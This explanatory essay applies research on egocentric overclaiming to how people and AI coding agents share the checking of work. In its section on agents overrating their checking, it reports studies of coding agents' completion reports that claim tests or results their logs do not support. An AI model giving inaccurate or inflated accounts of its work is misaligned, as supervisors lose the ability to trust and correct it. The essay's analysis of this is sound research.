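# Who thinks they checked the work? Egocentric bias and responsibility for checking in human-AI handovers

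## What is a share of the checking when a person and an AI agent hand work to each other?

In the psychology of joint work, egocentric bias is people's tendency to overestimate how much of a shared task they did. Psychologists have documented it among spouses, athletes, students and other groups. Many people now share their work with an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs and carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Programmers give such agents whole tasks and come back later to a finished code change and a written account of it. Someone still has to check the change before it goes into use, and the person and the agent may each overestimate how much of that checking they did.

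A handover is the point at which one party passes a task or its output to another, who continues, accepts or rejects it. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) define it as the transfer of responsibility for an ongoing task, and say it is among the most frequent points of critical error in high-stakes work such as medicine. Whoever takes over usually depends on two incomplete accounts. System records are precise but leave out intent and anything no instrument captured. The outgoing worker's report includes intent and strategy but has omissions and memory lapses, and it can conflict with the records.

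### Two handovers and twenty checks

In an invented example, a supervisor in a payroll office asks an agent to change the payroll program to apply a new overtime rule. The agent edits the program and returns it. The office needs 20 separate checks before release. Six concern the brief, such as whether the rule as written matches the staff contract and whether it covers part-time workers. The other 14 concern the changed program, such as whether it pays night shifts correctly and leaves old payslips unchanged.

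Work changes hands twice here, first when the supervisor gives the agent the brief. The agent may not ask about gaps in the brief, though a supervisor could easily assume it will. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle underspecified tasks, found that agents rarely asked for clarification when constraints were unclear, and complied with those constraints less well. It advises users to decide beforehand which data the agent may open, and to separate permission to inspect a report from permission to open the underlying records, a distinction that matters in a payroll office.

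*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what coding agents had established before writing any code, as shown in their working records, with a validated list of the information each job required. Averaged over six underlying models, Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Coverage fell in the same order for Codex and OpenCode, to 37.1% and 24.8% for constraints and validation. These figures suggest that a supervisor should not count on an agent to have worked out from the brief alone what checking the job needs. They do not measure missing checks, because an agent with an incomplete plan may still test thoroughly afterwards.

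The person doesn't supply all the requirements, either. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced where requirements came from in 638 real conversations between people and chat models. People did 75 to 89% of the goal-setting, depending on the kind of task, but the models' share grew as the goals became more specific, and models often introduced technical constraints and correctness checks that users rarely specified. Autonomous agents contributed far fewer of the requirements than chat models did (in data analysis, about 6% against 47%). Still, an agent that finds no rounding rule in the overtime brief has to adopt one, and the supervisor may later read that rule as part of the original request, in which case nobody has compared it with the contract.

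In the second handover, the agent returns the program with a completion report, which states what the agent did, tested and left undone. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines the writings of four experienced programmers who took up coding agents early, in 2025. Their agents ran tests and other automatic checks on their own output, while the programmers decided how deeply to review and what counted as evidence that a change worked. The same researchers surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and received 242 usable responses, though not from a representative sample. Agents were more involved than before, and respondents overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. Since both the person and the agent do some of the checking in this handover, it makes sense to ask how much each did.

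### Overclaiming and the sum test

Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) point out in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* that people overestimate their contribution to bad outcomes as well as good ones, which a wish to look good cannot explain. The bias can arise because people are always present for their own work and often absent for other people's, which makes their own work easier to notice and recall.

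Egocentric bias shows up in a group as overclaiming. As Schroeder, Caruso and Epley point out in *Many hands make overlooked work*, the members of a group cannot be responsible for more than 100% of its output, yet their claims routinely add up to more. To run the sum test, a researcher asks each party separately what percentage of the same task it did, adds the answers and compares the total with 100%. Ross and Sicoly did this in 1979 with married couples and their household tasks.

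Adding up the two parties' claimed shares is a useful test because it needs no record of who did what. If the claims total 125%, at least one is too high, though the total does not show which. Both claims can still be wrong when the total is exactly 100%, because one party may claim too much and the other too little by the same amount.

The two parties' counts can add up to more than the number of checks, because both can run the same check. If the supervisor ran 14 of the 20 checks and the agent ran 12, the counts add up to 26 without either overclaiming, because both ran at least six of the checks. The percentages therefore have to be shares of all the checking that took place, counting a check that both parties ran once for each of them.

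Suppose the agent ran nine checks, all on the program, and the supervisor ran six: four on the brief and two that repeated the agent's checks on the program. The agent then did 60% of the 15 acts of checking and the supervisor did 40%. If the supervisor claims 55% and the agent's answer is 70%, the total is 125%, an overclaim of 25 points. This sum leaves out the seven of the 20 checks that nobody ran, two on the brief and five on the program. The supervisor and the agent could therefore give accurate shares, pass the test, and still release a program with about a third of its checks missing.

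A related pattern is the self-serving asymmetry, which means claiming more credit for shared successes than blame for shared failures. It can occur without overclaiming. If two partners each claim half of every success and 40% of every failure, their claims total 100% for successes and 80% for failures. The terms overlap in the literature. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), in which pairs of AI agents divided credit and blame, uses "egocentric" for the difference between the credit and the blame claimed. Such a difference does not by itself show that the claims total more than 100%.

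### Duty, cause and blame

If someone asks the supervisor "how responsible were you for the checking?", the answer depends on what the supervisor takes "responsible" to mean. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, sort the meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Role responsibility is the tasks and duties that come with a party's role. A party has causal responsibility if it helped bring about the outcome. Their scheme also includes legal liability and moral responsibility, which for the payroll office can be grouped together as blame.

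Suppose the new program underpays the night shift. The supervisor has the role responsibility, because the office had assigned them the night-shift check. The agent wrote the faulty line and the supervisor approved it, so both are causes, at least on the standard that Porter and colleagues suggest, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. On their account, a party deserves moral blame only if it also could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. They hold that an AI system can have assigned tasks but no moral duties, because it is not a voluntary actor, and no legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a legal person. Saying that the agent owes a check then means only that someone gave it that task. Other people may still blame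 the agent.

Assignments can go wrong before anyone starts to check. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, adopts a classification in which a role responsibility can be unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. For example, the rounding check might be on nobody's list, or the night-shift check might be on a list that never reached the supervisor.

In ordinary operation, too, a person's duties can differ from their causal influence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) treats causal responsibility as a matter of degree and calculates it with information theory. It gives several reasons why a person with a full set of duties may have little influence on the outcome. The person may lack the authority to act, or the system may be too opaque to control. Even someone with authority to override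 every decision may hardly change the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A supervisor who can reject any change, but who reads only the agent's summary and always approves, is in roughly this position. If that supervisor claimed 80% of the responsibility, the figure could be an accurate description of their duty but far too high as an estimate of how much of the work they did.

### Checking done, owed and expected

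For the same reason, we need to split "my share of the checking" into separate quantities. The payroll office example can illustrate each quantity with one sentence from the person and one from the AI agent.

| Quantity | Meaning | The supervisor | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking done | The verification a party has actually carried out | "I compared ten payslips by hand." | "I ran the overtime tests and they passed." |
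| Checking owed | The verification a party is assigned, or believes it has a duty to carry out | "Nothing goes out until I have reviewed it." | "My instructions require a full test run before I return the program." |
| Checking expected | The verification a party assumes the other side has done or will do | "The agent will have tested the night-shift rates." | "The supervisor will compare the rule with the staff contract." |

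Errors in these quantities have different consequences. A supervisor who overstates the checking done falsely reassures whoever relies on the release. One who overstates the checking owed is more likely to waste time repeating work that was the agent's responsibility. Inflated expectations are awkward for any study of overclaiming, because neither party has to claim a check it did not do. Both sentences in the last row of the table can still be false, with the night-shift rates untested and the contract unread.

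A user can remain responsible for evaluating all of an agent's code but evaluate only part of it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed one such user after a session with a programming agent. The participant understood the expected output but not all of the implementation, accepted the code, and ran the test cases.

Written records seldom show a shortfall of this kind. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, analysed 121 archived documents about coding agents, including product documentation, platform controls and providers' terms. The terms give the user a duty to verify, but in the documentation they collected, no artifact records that the user fulfilled it. When a reviewer approves a change, the platform stores the approval but not what the reviewer read or understood. Any account of how much checking the supervisor did therefore has to come largely from memory.

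### What it means for an agent to overrate its checking

An agent's work usually leaves more evidence, because its log contains the commands it ran and their output. We can then say that an agent overrates its checking when it reports more than its log supports. If the completion report lists 12 checks and the log contains nine, the agent has overstated its checking by three. If the report lists the right nine and adds that the program now pays all staff correctly, the count is accurate but the log doesn't support the conclusion. Neither judgment assumes that the agent is vain or has experiences. Ververs and colleagues describe a similar approach to human terms in general, which they call the engineering view, where researchers define a property as something measurable and then measure it in the model. If Caruso and colleagues are right about memory and attention, people can also overrate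 their share of the work without being vain.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in coding agents' reports from real programming sessions with the conversation and tool records that preceded each report. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established. The absence of a test was not enough on its own. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. In one session from the same collection, an agent added code to set up a database and stated that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the setup routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

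The 37% is a share of reports, so a long report with one bad claim counts the same as a report that is wrong throughout. The claims also cover the work in general, not only the checking. The method also requires the log. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that another party needs to reproduce a run. Without such traces, a recipient can rerun the code but cannot easily tell what the agent checked.

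One can also ask an agent what percentage of the checking it did. The sum test can use this contribution estimate, but the estimate may not match what the agent's completion reports imply, because the agent is answering a new question.

### The available evidence

No published study seems to have asked both a person and an agent to estimate their shares of the checking in the same handover. The closest result on the human side comes from Kim and colleagues, who had ten people plan a trip with a language model, rate their own contribution on a five-point scale, and rate it again after inspecting an analysis of their conversation. Participants' ratings of their part in carrying out the work fell by an average of 1.8 points, which is a large drop. However, the sample was small, the scores on the screen may have anchored the second ratings, and the questions covered contribution without singling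 out checking.

Other studies address separate parts of the problem. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people who had worked with AI were worse at recalling which ideas were theirs, and more confident than their accuracy warranted. This is relevant to the extent that supervisors have to recall from memory what they checked. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) asked whom people hold responsible for a mistake, which is closer to a question about blame than about work done. Studies of agents have compared their reports with logs and had them divide credit and blame with other agents. The evidence from the sum test itself comes from groups of people. Adding a person's estimate from one of these studies to an agent's estimate from another would not be a sum test, because the two estimates would not be shares of the same task.

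## How well established is it that people overrate their own share of joint work?

Most explanations of overclaiming go back to *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, a 1979 paper by the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly. "Availability" is the ease with which something comes to mind. Ross and Sicoly proposed that people judge their share of joint work from the contributions they can remember, which are mostly their own.

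### The 1979 experiments

Ross and Sicoly asked members of existing discussion groups how much each person had contributed. Members gave themselves more credit than the others gave them. This shows that members disagreed in their own favour, but it doesn't show who was wrong.

The best-known experiment involved 37 married couples. Each spouse separately considered 20 activities, such as making breakfast, shopping for groceries, making important decisions and causing arguments. For each activity, they marked a 150-millimetre line running from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband", rather than giving a percentage. Ross and Sicoly added the lengths that the two spouses had claimed for themselves, so a sum above 150 millimetres meant overclaiming.

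The sum was too long by 4.67 millimetres on average, about 3% of the line, so *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) gives the couples' total as 103%. The excess was small, less than two percentage points per spouse, though most marks fell near the middle of the line. It was also fairly consistent, since couples overclaimed on 16 of the 20 activities and 27 of the 37 couples overclaimed overall. If couples were equally likely to land above or below 150 millimetres, a split as uneven as 27 of 37 would occur in fewer than one in a hundred samples.

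Spouses also overclaimed responsibility for causing arguments, which is hard to explain by vanity. When they listed examples of what each partner had done, they gave an average of 10.9 for themselves and 8.1 for their spouse. Couples with a larger gap between the two lists tended to overclaim more (correlation 0.50). This fits the memory proposal, although a spouse who already believes they do most of the housework may search harder for examples of it.

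In the laboratory, students discussed a problem together and later recalled the discussion and divided responsibility for it. They remembered more of their own contributions than of their partner's, and took more responsibility than their partner gave them. The experimenters had told some students that their group had done well and others that it had done badly. Those told it had done badly accepted less responsibility, so the wish to look good did play a part here.

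Ross and Sicoly also asked college basketball players to describe a turning point in a recent game and to explain the result. Players on both winning and losing teams mostly pointed to something their own team had done. This shows a bias toward one's own team, but it is little evidence of how teammates would divide the credit among themselves. Another experiment came closer to testing why people overrate their own share. Ross and Sicoly asked graduate students to think about either their own or their supervisor's contributions to their undergraduate thesis. Those who thought about the supervisor's contributions gave the supervisor a larger share.

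### Tasks where the true shares are known

Nobody knows how much of the housework each spouse did. Kinnl, Möller and Walter (2023), in *Borrowed Plumes*, avoided this problem with a sliding puzzle, in which players arrange eight numbered tiles in order on a three-by-three grid. They recruited 2,747 people online and put them into anonymous pairs, and the partners took turns moving a tile. A move was good if it reduced the minimum number of moves still needed and bad if it increased it. A player's true share was their good moves minus their bad moves, as a percentage of the pair's good moves minus the pair's bad moves. The players knew this definition but could hardly keep count within the two-minute time limit.

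One group of players earned more the closer their claim came to the truth. They claimed 55.5% of the work on average, 6.1 percentage points more than they had done, so two such claims total 111%. The average doesn't show how inaccurate the individual claims were. A player who had done 20 points more of the work than another claimed only two or three points more.

The excess was much larger in *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations* (Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang, 2023). Groups of three solved a riddle by text chat, then each member divided 100% of the credit among the three, again with payment for accuracy. The 291 participants in the main version gave themselves 51% on average, while outside raters who read the chats gave them 33%. The average overclaim of about 18 points doesn't depend on the raters' judgment, because the true shares in a group of three must average a third. It therefore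 holds even though the raters could not see any thinking that stayed out of the chat.

Lepper and colleagues repeated the exercise with an arithmetic game, which let them count the sums each member had solved. Participants claimed an average of 41% to 44% of the credit, depending on the version. They also guessed, on average, that they had solved over 40% of their group's sums, so they were wrong about a plain count as well as the credit they deserved.

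None of these experiments repeats the couples study, but overclaiming appears in all of them, and Caruso and colleagues list further examples from fund-raising and athletics. Herz, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias*, found it among scientists regardless of their position in the author list. The size of the bias varies too much for a single figure to be useful.

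### How a total can exceed 100% without egocentrism

If people overestimate their own share as often as they underestimate it, the errors cancel out on average. By chance, about half of all couples would still claim shares that add up to more than 100%, so a total of 125% from one couple is no evidence of bias, and detecting it takes many couples.

Errors on a percentage scale don't always cancel out, though. Someone who did 10% of the work can overshoot by 90 points but undershoot by only 10. People who are unsure may also drift towards the middle of the scale. Suppose each member's answer lies a fraction p of the way from their true share to 50%. A member who did s% of the work then claims (1 − p)s + 50p, and the claims in a group of n people add up to

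100 + 50p(n − 2).

In a pair the second term is zero, because one partner's overestimate exactly offsets the other's underestimate, and the total is 100% however unsure they are. In larger groups most members did less than half the work, so most of them overestimate their share, and the total grows with every member added.

This matters for the best-known later finding, by Schroeder and colleagues, that overclaiming increases with group size. They attribute the increase to egocentrism, since people in a larger group have more contributions from others to overlook. Schroeder describes the most careful of their four studies, in which 339 visitors to a Chicago science museum were randomly assigned to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip as many times as they could in a minute while a counter recorded the squeezes. Members of half the teams estimated only their own share, while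 members of the other half estimated each teammate's share first. The shares people claimed for themselves added up to 104% in teams of three and nearly 114% in teams of six. Random assignment means that group size caused the difference, and pride probably doesn't explain the overclaiming, since few people take much pride in squeezing a handgrip.

But the formula gives almost the same totals without any egocentrism. If p is 0.075, so that each person's estimate moves less than a tenth of the way towards 50%, the members' claims add up to about 104% in teams of three and 115% in teams of six.

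The table below compares the totals. For the puzzle, the riddle and the arithmetic game, the total is the average claim multiplied by group size.

| Task | People in the group | Total claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities | 2 | 103% | Ross and Sicoly |
| Sliding puzzle, paid for accuracy | 2 | 111% | Kinnl and colleagues |
| Handgrip contest | 3 | 104% | Schroeder and colleagues |
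| Handgrip contest | 6 | 114% | Schroeder and colleagues |
| Arithmetic game | 3 | 122–133% | Lepper and colleagues |
| Riddle | 3 | 153% | Lepper and colleagues |

Drift towards the middle remains a serious rival explanation for the handgrip totals and for the growth of overclaiming with group size. It cannot explain the results for pairs, where it adds nothing to the total, or the riddle, where three people who all answered 50% would reach only 150%.

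Trouble with numbers probably also inflates some totals. Putnam, Yamashiro and colleagues (2024), in *Collective overclaiming is related to collective narcissism and numeracy*, asked people from 12 US states how much their home state had contributed to the country's history. People who were worse with numbers tended to claim more, as did those with an inflated view of their group's importance. Partners may also define the task differently. If one spouse counts planning the meals as part of cooking and the other counts only time at the stove, both can be right by their own definition even if their claims add up to 120%. A study of checking would soon have the same problem, since one party may count reading a summary as a check and the other may not.

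### Some very large totals

Readers may see a total of 140% cited, which is far above those in the table. It comes from a survey by Caruso and colleagues of people who had written journal articles with three to six authors. To compare groups of different sizes, they multiplied each person's claimed share by the number of authors, so a claim of 30% on a four-author article scored 120%. The average score was 140%. Schroeder later described this as the authors' estimates adding up to 140%, but Caruso and colleagues had warned against comparing the score with 100%. First authors usually do more than an equal share, and 46% of them answered the survey, compared with 10% of fourth authors, so the average could exceed 100% even if every claim were accurate.

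Adding the average claims of first, second and third authors (60%, 38% and 30%) gives a less inflated total of 128%. This figure is rough because the averages mix articles with different numbers of authors.

The reanalysis by group size has a similar problem. Schroeder gives totals of 205% for articles with three authors and 261% for articles with six, based on first authors' claims. If these totals were again calculated by multiplying a claim by the number of authors, they could rise with group size even if every claim were accurate. A first author who really did half the work would produce a total of 150% in a group of three and 300% in a group of six.

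In another of the four studies, 1,962 people recalled a group they had once belonged to. Their claims implied totals of 141% for small groups and 171% for large ones, and 236% for members of large groups who estimated only their own share. The study had to extrapolate each total from one member's answer, and people may choose to recall groups in which they did a lot. The figures are therefore better evidence that group size and the question asked affect people's answers than evidence of how much people overclaim.

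### What causes it

Researchers have proposed several causes: people want to look good, recall their own work more easily, pay too little attention to others' work, and have better information about their own. These causes can all act at once, but some results help to separate them.

The wish to look good does raise claims. Kinnl and colleagues paid a second group of players more for higher claims, and their average claim was 67.2%, compared with 55.5% among players who earned more for accuracy. But the players paid for accuracy also claimed too much, and most of their smaller excess seems to have been an honest mistake. PsyPost reported Schroeder's remark that participants were surprised by the extent of overclaiming and thought their own answers accurate. In the riddle groups, people who overrated their score on a science quiz were no more likely to overclaim than anyone else, which is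 a further reason to doubt that conceit is the main cause.

In an experiment on recall, Caruso and colleagues asked 101 people in a Harvard dining hall to think of a group project and list either three or ten things they had contributed to it. Those who listed ten claimed a smaller share of the work than those who listed three (135% against 164%, again multiplied by group size). Three examples come to mind easily, which gives people the impression that there are many more, while struggling to find a tenth gives them the impression that there are few others. People therefore seem to judge their share at least partly by how easily their contributions come to mind, not by how many they can name.

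Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain overclaiming. In the main version of the riddle experiment, participants overclaimed by around 18 points even though they had the transcript of their group's chat in front of them while they divided the credit. Others, who divided it three days later without the transcript, overclaimed by about the same amount. So a complete record of who did what may not be enough to correct people's estimates if they read it with their own part in mind.

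The evidence for neglect of others is more direct. In the survey of authors, Caruso and colleagues asked some respondents to write down their coauthors' initials and think about what each had done. This lowered the average score from 140% to 123%. Neither score can be compared with 100%, but they can be compared with each other because both groups responded at similar rates. Schroeder and colleagues tested whether people lower their claims merely to make the numbers add up. They asked some members of MBA study groups only to list the others' names, without giving figures for them. Claims still fell, as Chicago Booth's *Why teams overinflate their contributions* also reports.

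Such prompts give people no new facts, so any bias they remove must have come from attention or recall, not from a lack of information. Some of the remaining bias could arise because people have better information about themselves than about others. A puzzle player sees all of their partner's moves but knows only the plan behind their own, so a partner's good move may look pointless to them.

### Why considering the partner can make things worse

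If people overclaim because they neglect others, an obvious remedy is to have them think about their partners' work, but Caruso and colleagues found a drawback. Among authors who had considered their coauthors, those who claimed more of the work were less interested in a new project with the same group (a correlation of −0.40), while claims and interest were almost unrelated among authors who had thought only of themselves.

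The dining-hall experiment allows a firmer conclusion about cause, because the researchers influenced how much people felt they had contributed. Among people prompted to think about the other members, those who had listed three contributions rated their wish to work with the group again at 4.1 on a seven-point scale. Those who had listed ten, and so felt they had done less, rated it at 5.4. Without the prompt, the two groups hardly differed. Presumably, people who believe they did most of the work feel cheated when they look closely at what the others did, while people who did little feel grateful. The prompt reduces the overclaim but draws attention to the remaining inequality, so it may discourage the people a group most needs to keep.

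### When people underclaim, and which kind of task checking is

People sometimes underrate their share of joint work. In three studies reported in *On the genesis of inflated (and deflated) judgments of responsibility* (Kruger and Savitsky, 2009), people focused on their own contributions and thought less about their collaborators'. They therefore overestimated their share of tasks to which everyone contributed a lot, and underestimated their share of tasks to which everyone contributed little. Both kinds of task reflected well on the person who did them, so vanity doesn't explain the difference.

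Suppose two colleagues each wash the dishes 100 times a year and each clean the oven once, so each does half of both jobs. A colleague who thinks mainly of their own efforts will recall a lot of dishwashing and perhaps claim 60% of it, but will recall hardly any oven-cleaning and perhaps claim 30%. If both do this, their claims will total 120% for the dishes and 60% for the oven. Similarly, people tend to rate themselves above average at easy things and below average at hard ones.

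Much of the evidence for overclaiming comes from frequent tasks like dishwashing, and only some checking is that frequent. A programmer who runs the tests after every small change does so dozens of times a week, and two programmers who both work this way would probably overclaim. But a payroll supervisor might compare an overtime rule with the staff contract only once a year. If two supervisors shared that job, each might well claim to have done less than half of it.

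By the same logic, if each party ran only one or two checks, their claimed shares of the checking may total well under 100%. An observer who looks only for overclaiming would find nothing wrong, even though nobody checked much. A low total could be a useful warning if someone adds up the claims.

A handover between a person and an agent differs from all of these tasks because the two can do such unequal amounts of work. The agent may run hundreds of automatic tests while the supervisor reads two pages. The supervisor may think only of those two pages and claim a small share, which would be roughly accurate, or may remember an hour of hard concentration and claim a large one. Kruger and Savitsky offer no clear prediction for such a case, because in their account the share people claim depends on whether contributions in general are plentiful or few.

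One finding does suggest that supervisors overclaim. Schroeder reports an experiment in which groups of three workers claimed about 110% in total, while groups of two workers and a manager claimed about 120%. The manager's contribution may be harder to compare with the workers' because it is a different kind of work, as is reviewing an agent's work. But the excess could equally have come from the two workers.

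Checking is probably too mixed an activity for a single prediction about how people will judge their share of it. Researchers would do better to ask about particular checks, such as running the tests or comparing the rule with the contract, than about checking as a whole. They would also have to ask how much checking each person actually did. A person can believe that they did most of the checking and still have done very little, perhaps because they thought others would take care of the rest.

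### What people expect their partners to claim

People also form views about how their partners will divide the credit. In *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, Kruger and Gilovich (1999) had married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players divide responsibility for good and bad joint outcomes, then predict how others would divide it. Participants expected others to take too much credit for the good outcomes and too little blame for the bad, and on average they overestimated this self-serving bias. Caruso and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that people tend to overclaim responsibility for bad outcomes too, which is nearly the reverse of what a cynic would predict.

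A husband who hears his wife claim 60% of the cooking may therefore conclude that she wants credit, when she is only remembering the meals she cooked. Similarly, people may be too suspicious of a colleague's motives when the colleague says "I tested most of it." The colleague's estimate may still be too high, so someone who discounts it because they wrongly suspect boasting could end up with about the right figure.

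This cynicism concerns what partners will say about work already done, and it need not affect how much checking people expect those partners to do. Someone may think a colleague exaggerates and still rely on that colleague to have run the tests.

### What depends on the partner being a person

If people overrate their share because their own work comes to mind first, as the memory and attention parts of the explanation suggest, they could do so whether a person or an AI did the rest. The size of the effect is uncertain even among people. Caruso and colleagues left two-author articles out of their survey because they expected little egocentrism in pairs, where the only other member is hard to overlook. The puzzle players' 111% suggests that pairs can still overclaim, but those partners could see each other's every move, whereas a supervisor who was away during the task saw none of the agent's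 work.

Other findings depend on a partner who can be hurt or can object. Schroeder notes that colleagues dislike people who take more credit than they deserve, and colleagues who feel they received too little may refuse to work with them again. UCLA Anderson Review describes overclaiming as a threat to motivation in organisations that rely on teamwork. An AI agent that receives too little credit does not leave for another employer, so its supervisor has one less reason to divide credit carefully.

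People also overclaimed less when they discussed their shares with teammates. In Lepper and colleagues' riddle groups, the average overclaim fell from about 18 points to 12.5 when members knew that their teammates would see their claims and, in most sessions, discussed them first. In the arithmetic game, members whose group agreed on the shares beforehand overclaimed by 5 points, compared with 11 for members whose group did not. The groups that agreed may have been more modest to begin with, but a large claim is plausibly harder to sustain when a teammate remembers the work differently and has a stake in saying so.

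Consideration for the partner also lowered claims in the sliding puzzle. In a third version, Kinnl and colleagues again paid players more for a higher claim, but took the extra money out of the partner's bonus. The average claim was 58.4%, against 67.2% when exaggeration cost the partner nothing.

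## Does overrating one's share lead to too much checking or too little?

It can lead to either. Someone who overrates their share of the checking done or expected tends to leave checks undone, while someone who overrates their share of the checking owed tends to duplicate checks.

Suppose the office requires 20 checks, and the agent ran eight but reported 12. Yang and colleagues found similarly unfaithful reports among coding agents. The supervisor ran six other checks but remembers nine. Together they claim 21 checks but ran only 14. Their seven false claims could include all six missing checks, in which case a manager who compared both lists with the required 20 would find no gap. The false claims do harm only if someone relies on them when deciding to stop checking. If the office reran all 20 checks anyway, the false claims would not affect the release.

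Suppose the supervisor and the agent each decide how many of 20 checks to take on before work starts. If each takes on 12 (60%), at least four checks are assigned to both. If each takes on only eight (40%), at least four are left unassigned. Each may take on so few because it expects the other to do the remaining 60%.

| What goes wrong | Supervisor | Agent | Total | Effect on the 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
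| Both overstate the checking done | Ran 6, remembers 9 | Ran 8, reports 12 | 21 claimed, 14 run | 6 are missing, but the work looks finished |
| Both accept too much of the checking owed | Accepts 12 (60%) | Accepts 12 (60%) | 24 accepted | At least 4 are duplicated |
| Both accept too little of the checking owed | Accepts 8 (40%) | Accepts 8 (40%) | 16 accepted | At least 4 belong to nobody |

Even duties that total 120% don't guarantee that someone covers every check. If the supervisor and the agent both took on the same 12 of 20 checks, nobody would cover the other eight. Duplicated work can still be useful, because the second check may catch an error that the first one missed. How often that happens depends on how careful the two checkers are and whether they tend to miss the same errors.

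### The arithmetic of double checking

Suppose a careful checker misses 20% of errors. A second checker who is equally careful and works independently will miss 20% of those, so 4% of all errors get through. But if each checker relaxes because the other is there, and each misses 50%, then 25% get through, which is more than the 20% that one careful checker would miss alone.

Two checkers do worse than one careful checker, who misses 20% of errors, only if both relax. If they relax equally, they must relax a lot, each missing more than about 45% of errors (the square root of 0.2). If only the supervisor becomes careless and the agent still misses 20%, the pair lets through at most 20%, even if the supervisor catches nothing. A careless second check is therefore no worse than no second check, unless expecting it makes the first checker careless too, or someone else trusts the result more because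 two parties approved it.

### When both checkers miss the same errors

The 4% figure assumes that an error the first checker missed is no harder than any other for the second checker to find. That assumption fails if the two share a blind spot. Suppose ten of every 100 errors come from a misreading of the overtime rule that the supervisor and the agent share, so neither can catch them. Each also misses ten of the other 90 by chance, so each still misses 20% of errors overall. Together they miss all ten of the shared errors and about one of the others (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1), so 11% get through instead of 4%.

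More generally, if each checker misses a fraction m of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that gets through is

m² + r × m(1 − m).

If two checks each miss 20% of errors, both will miss the same error 4% of the time when their misses are uncorrelated and 20% of the time when they are perfectly correlated, because the second check then catches no errors that the first one missed.

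*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of language models that judged the same claims. If their misses in checking a payroll program were correlated to the same degree, two models that each missed 20% of errors would both miss 8%, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Using models from different families lowered the correlation but did not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations among the more accurate models and among models from the same developer. When two models both answer a question wrongly, they also often choose the same wrong answer, about 60% of the time on one leaderboard cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). An office that asks a second agent to check the first can therefore expect less protection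 than two independent checkers would give.

A person and an agent may start with fewer shared blind spots, but the handover can create new ones. A supervisor who reads the agent's explanation of the overtime rule before reading the contract may adopt the agent's misreading.

Hospitals have a similar problem with double checks of medicines. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) observed 298 nurses giving medicines in a children's hospital. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse worked independently for only 36 of them (1%), and for 92.5% the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Among these doses, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). However, the check was missing or incomplete for only 231 doses, so the comparison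 group was small and the study cannot rule out a moderate benefit. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that policy did not require them to check (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps they paid more attention to a check they had chosen to make, or perhaps the nurses who volunteered were more careful anyway.

An experiment gives more direct evidence that independent checking helps. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had 198 people work in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. But records often don't show whether a check was independent. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and caution that a documented second check may not have been independent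 or attentive.

### Two people watching the same machine

Checkers who know about each other may also put in less effort. Diffusion of responsibility means each party does less, or feels less obliged, because others share the task. Psychologists call the loss of effort social loafing and measure it by comparing people in a team with people who do the same task alone. Much of the evidence about checking comes from experiments by Dietlind Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin.

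In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), 36 people operated a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to verify an automatic control system's decisions by opening two readings for each one. Some had sole responsibility for this task. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next workstation was verifying the same decisions, and that only the team's result would count. People working alone fully verified 112 of the 144 decisions on average, while those with a partner verified 85. Pairs verified 125 when counting every decision that at least one member had verified.

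The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that adding a second person had not made the system more reliable. But with only 36 participants, they could easily have missed a real gain. Someone working alone verified 78% of the decisions. If two people had each kept up that rate independently, without loafing, they would have covered about 95%, or 137 decisions. By this rough calculation, the pairs achieved about half of the extra coverage a second person could have provided.

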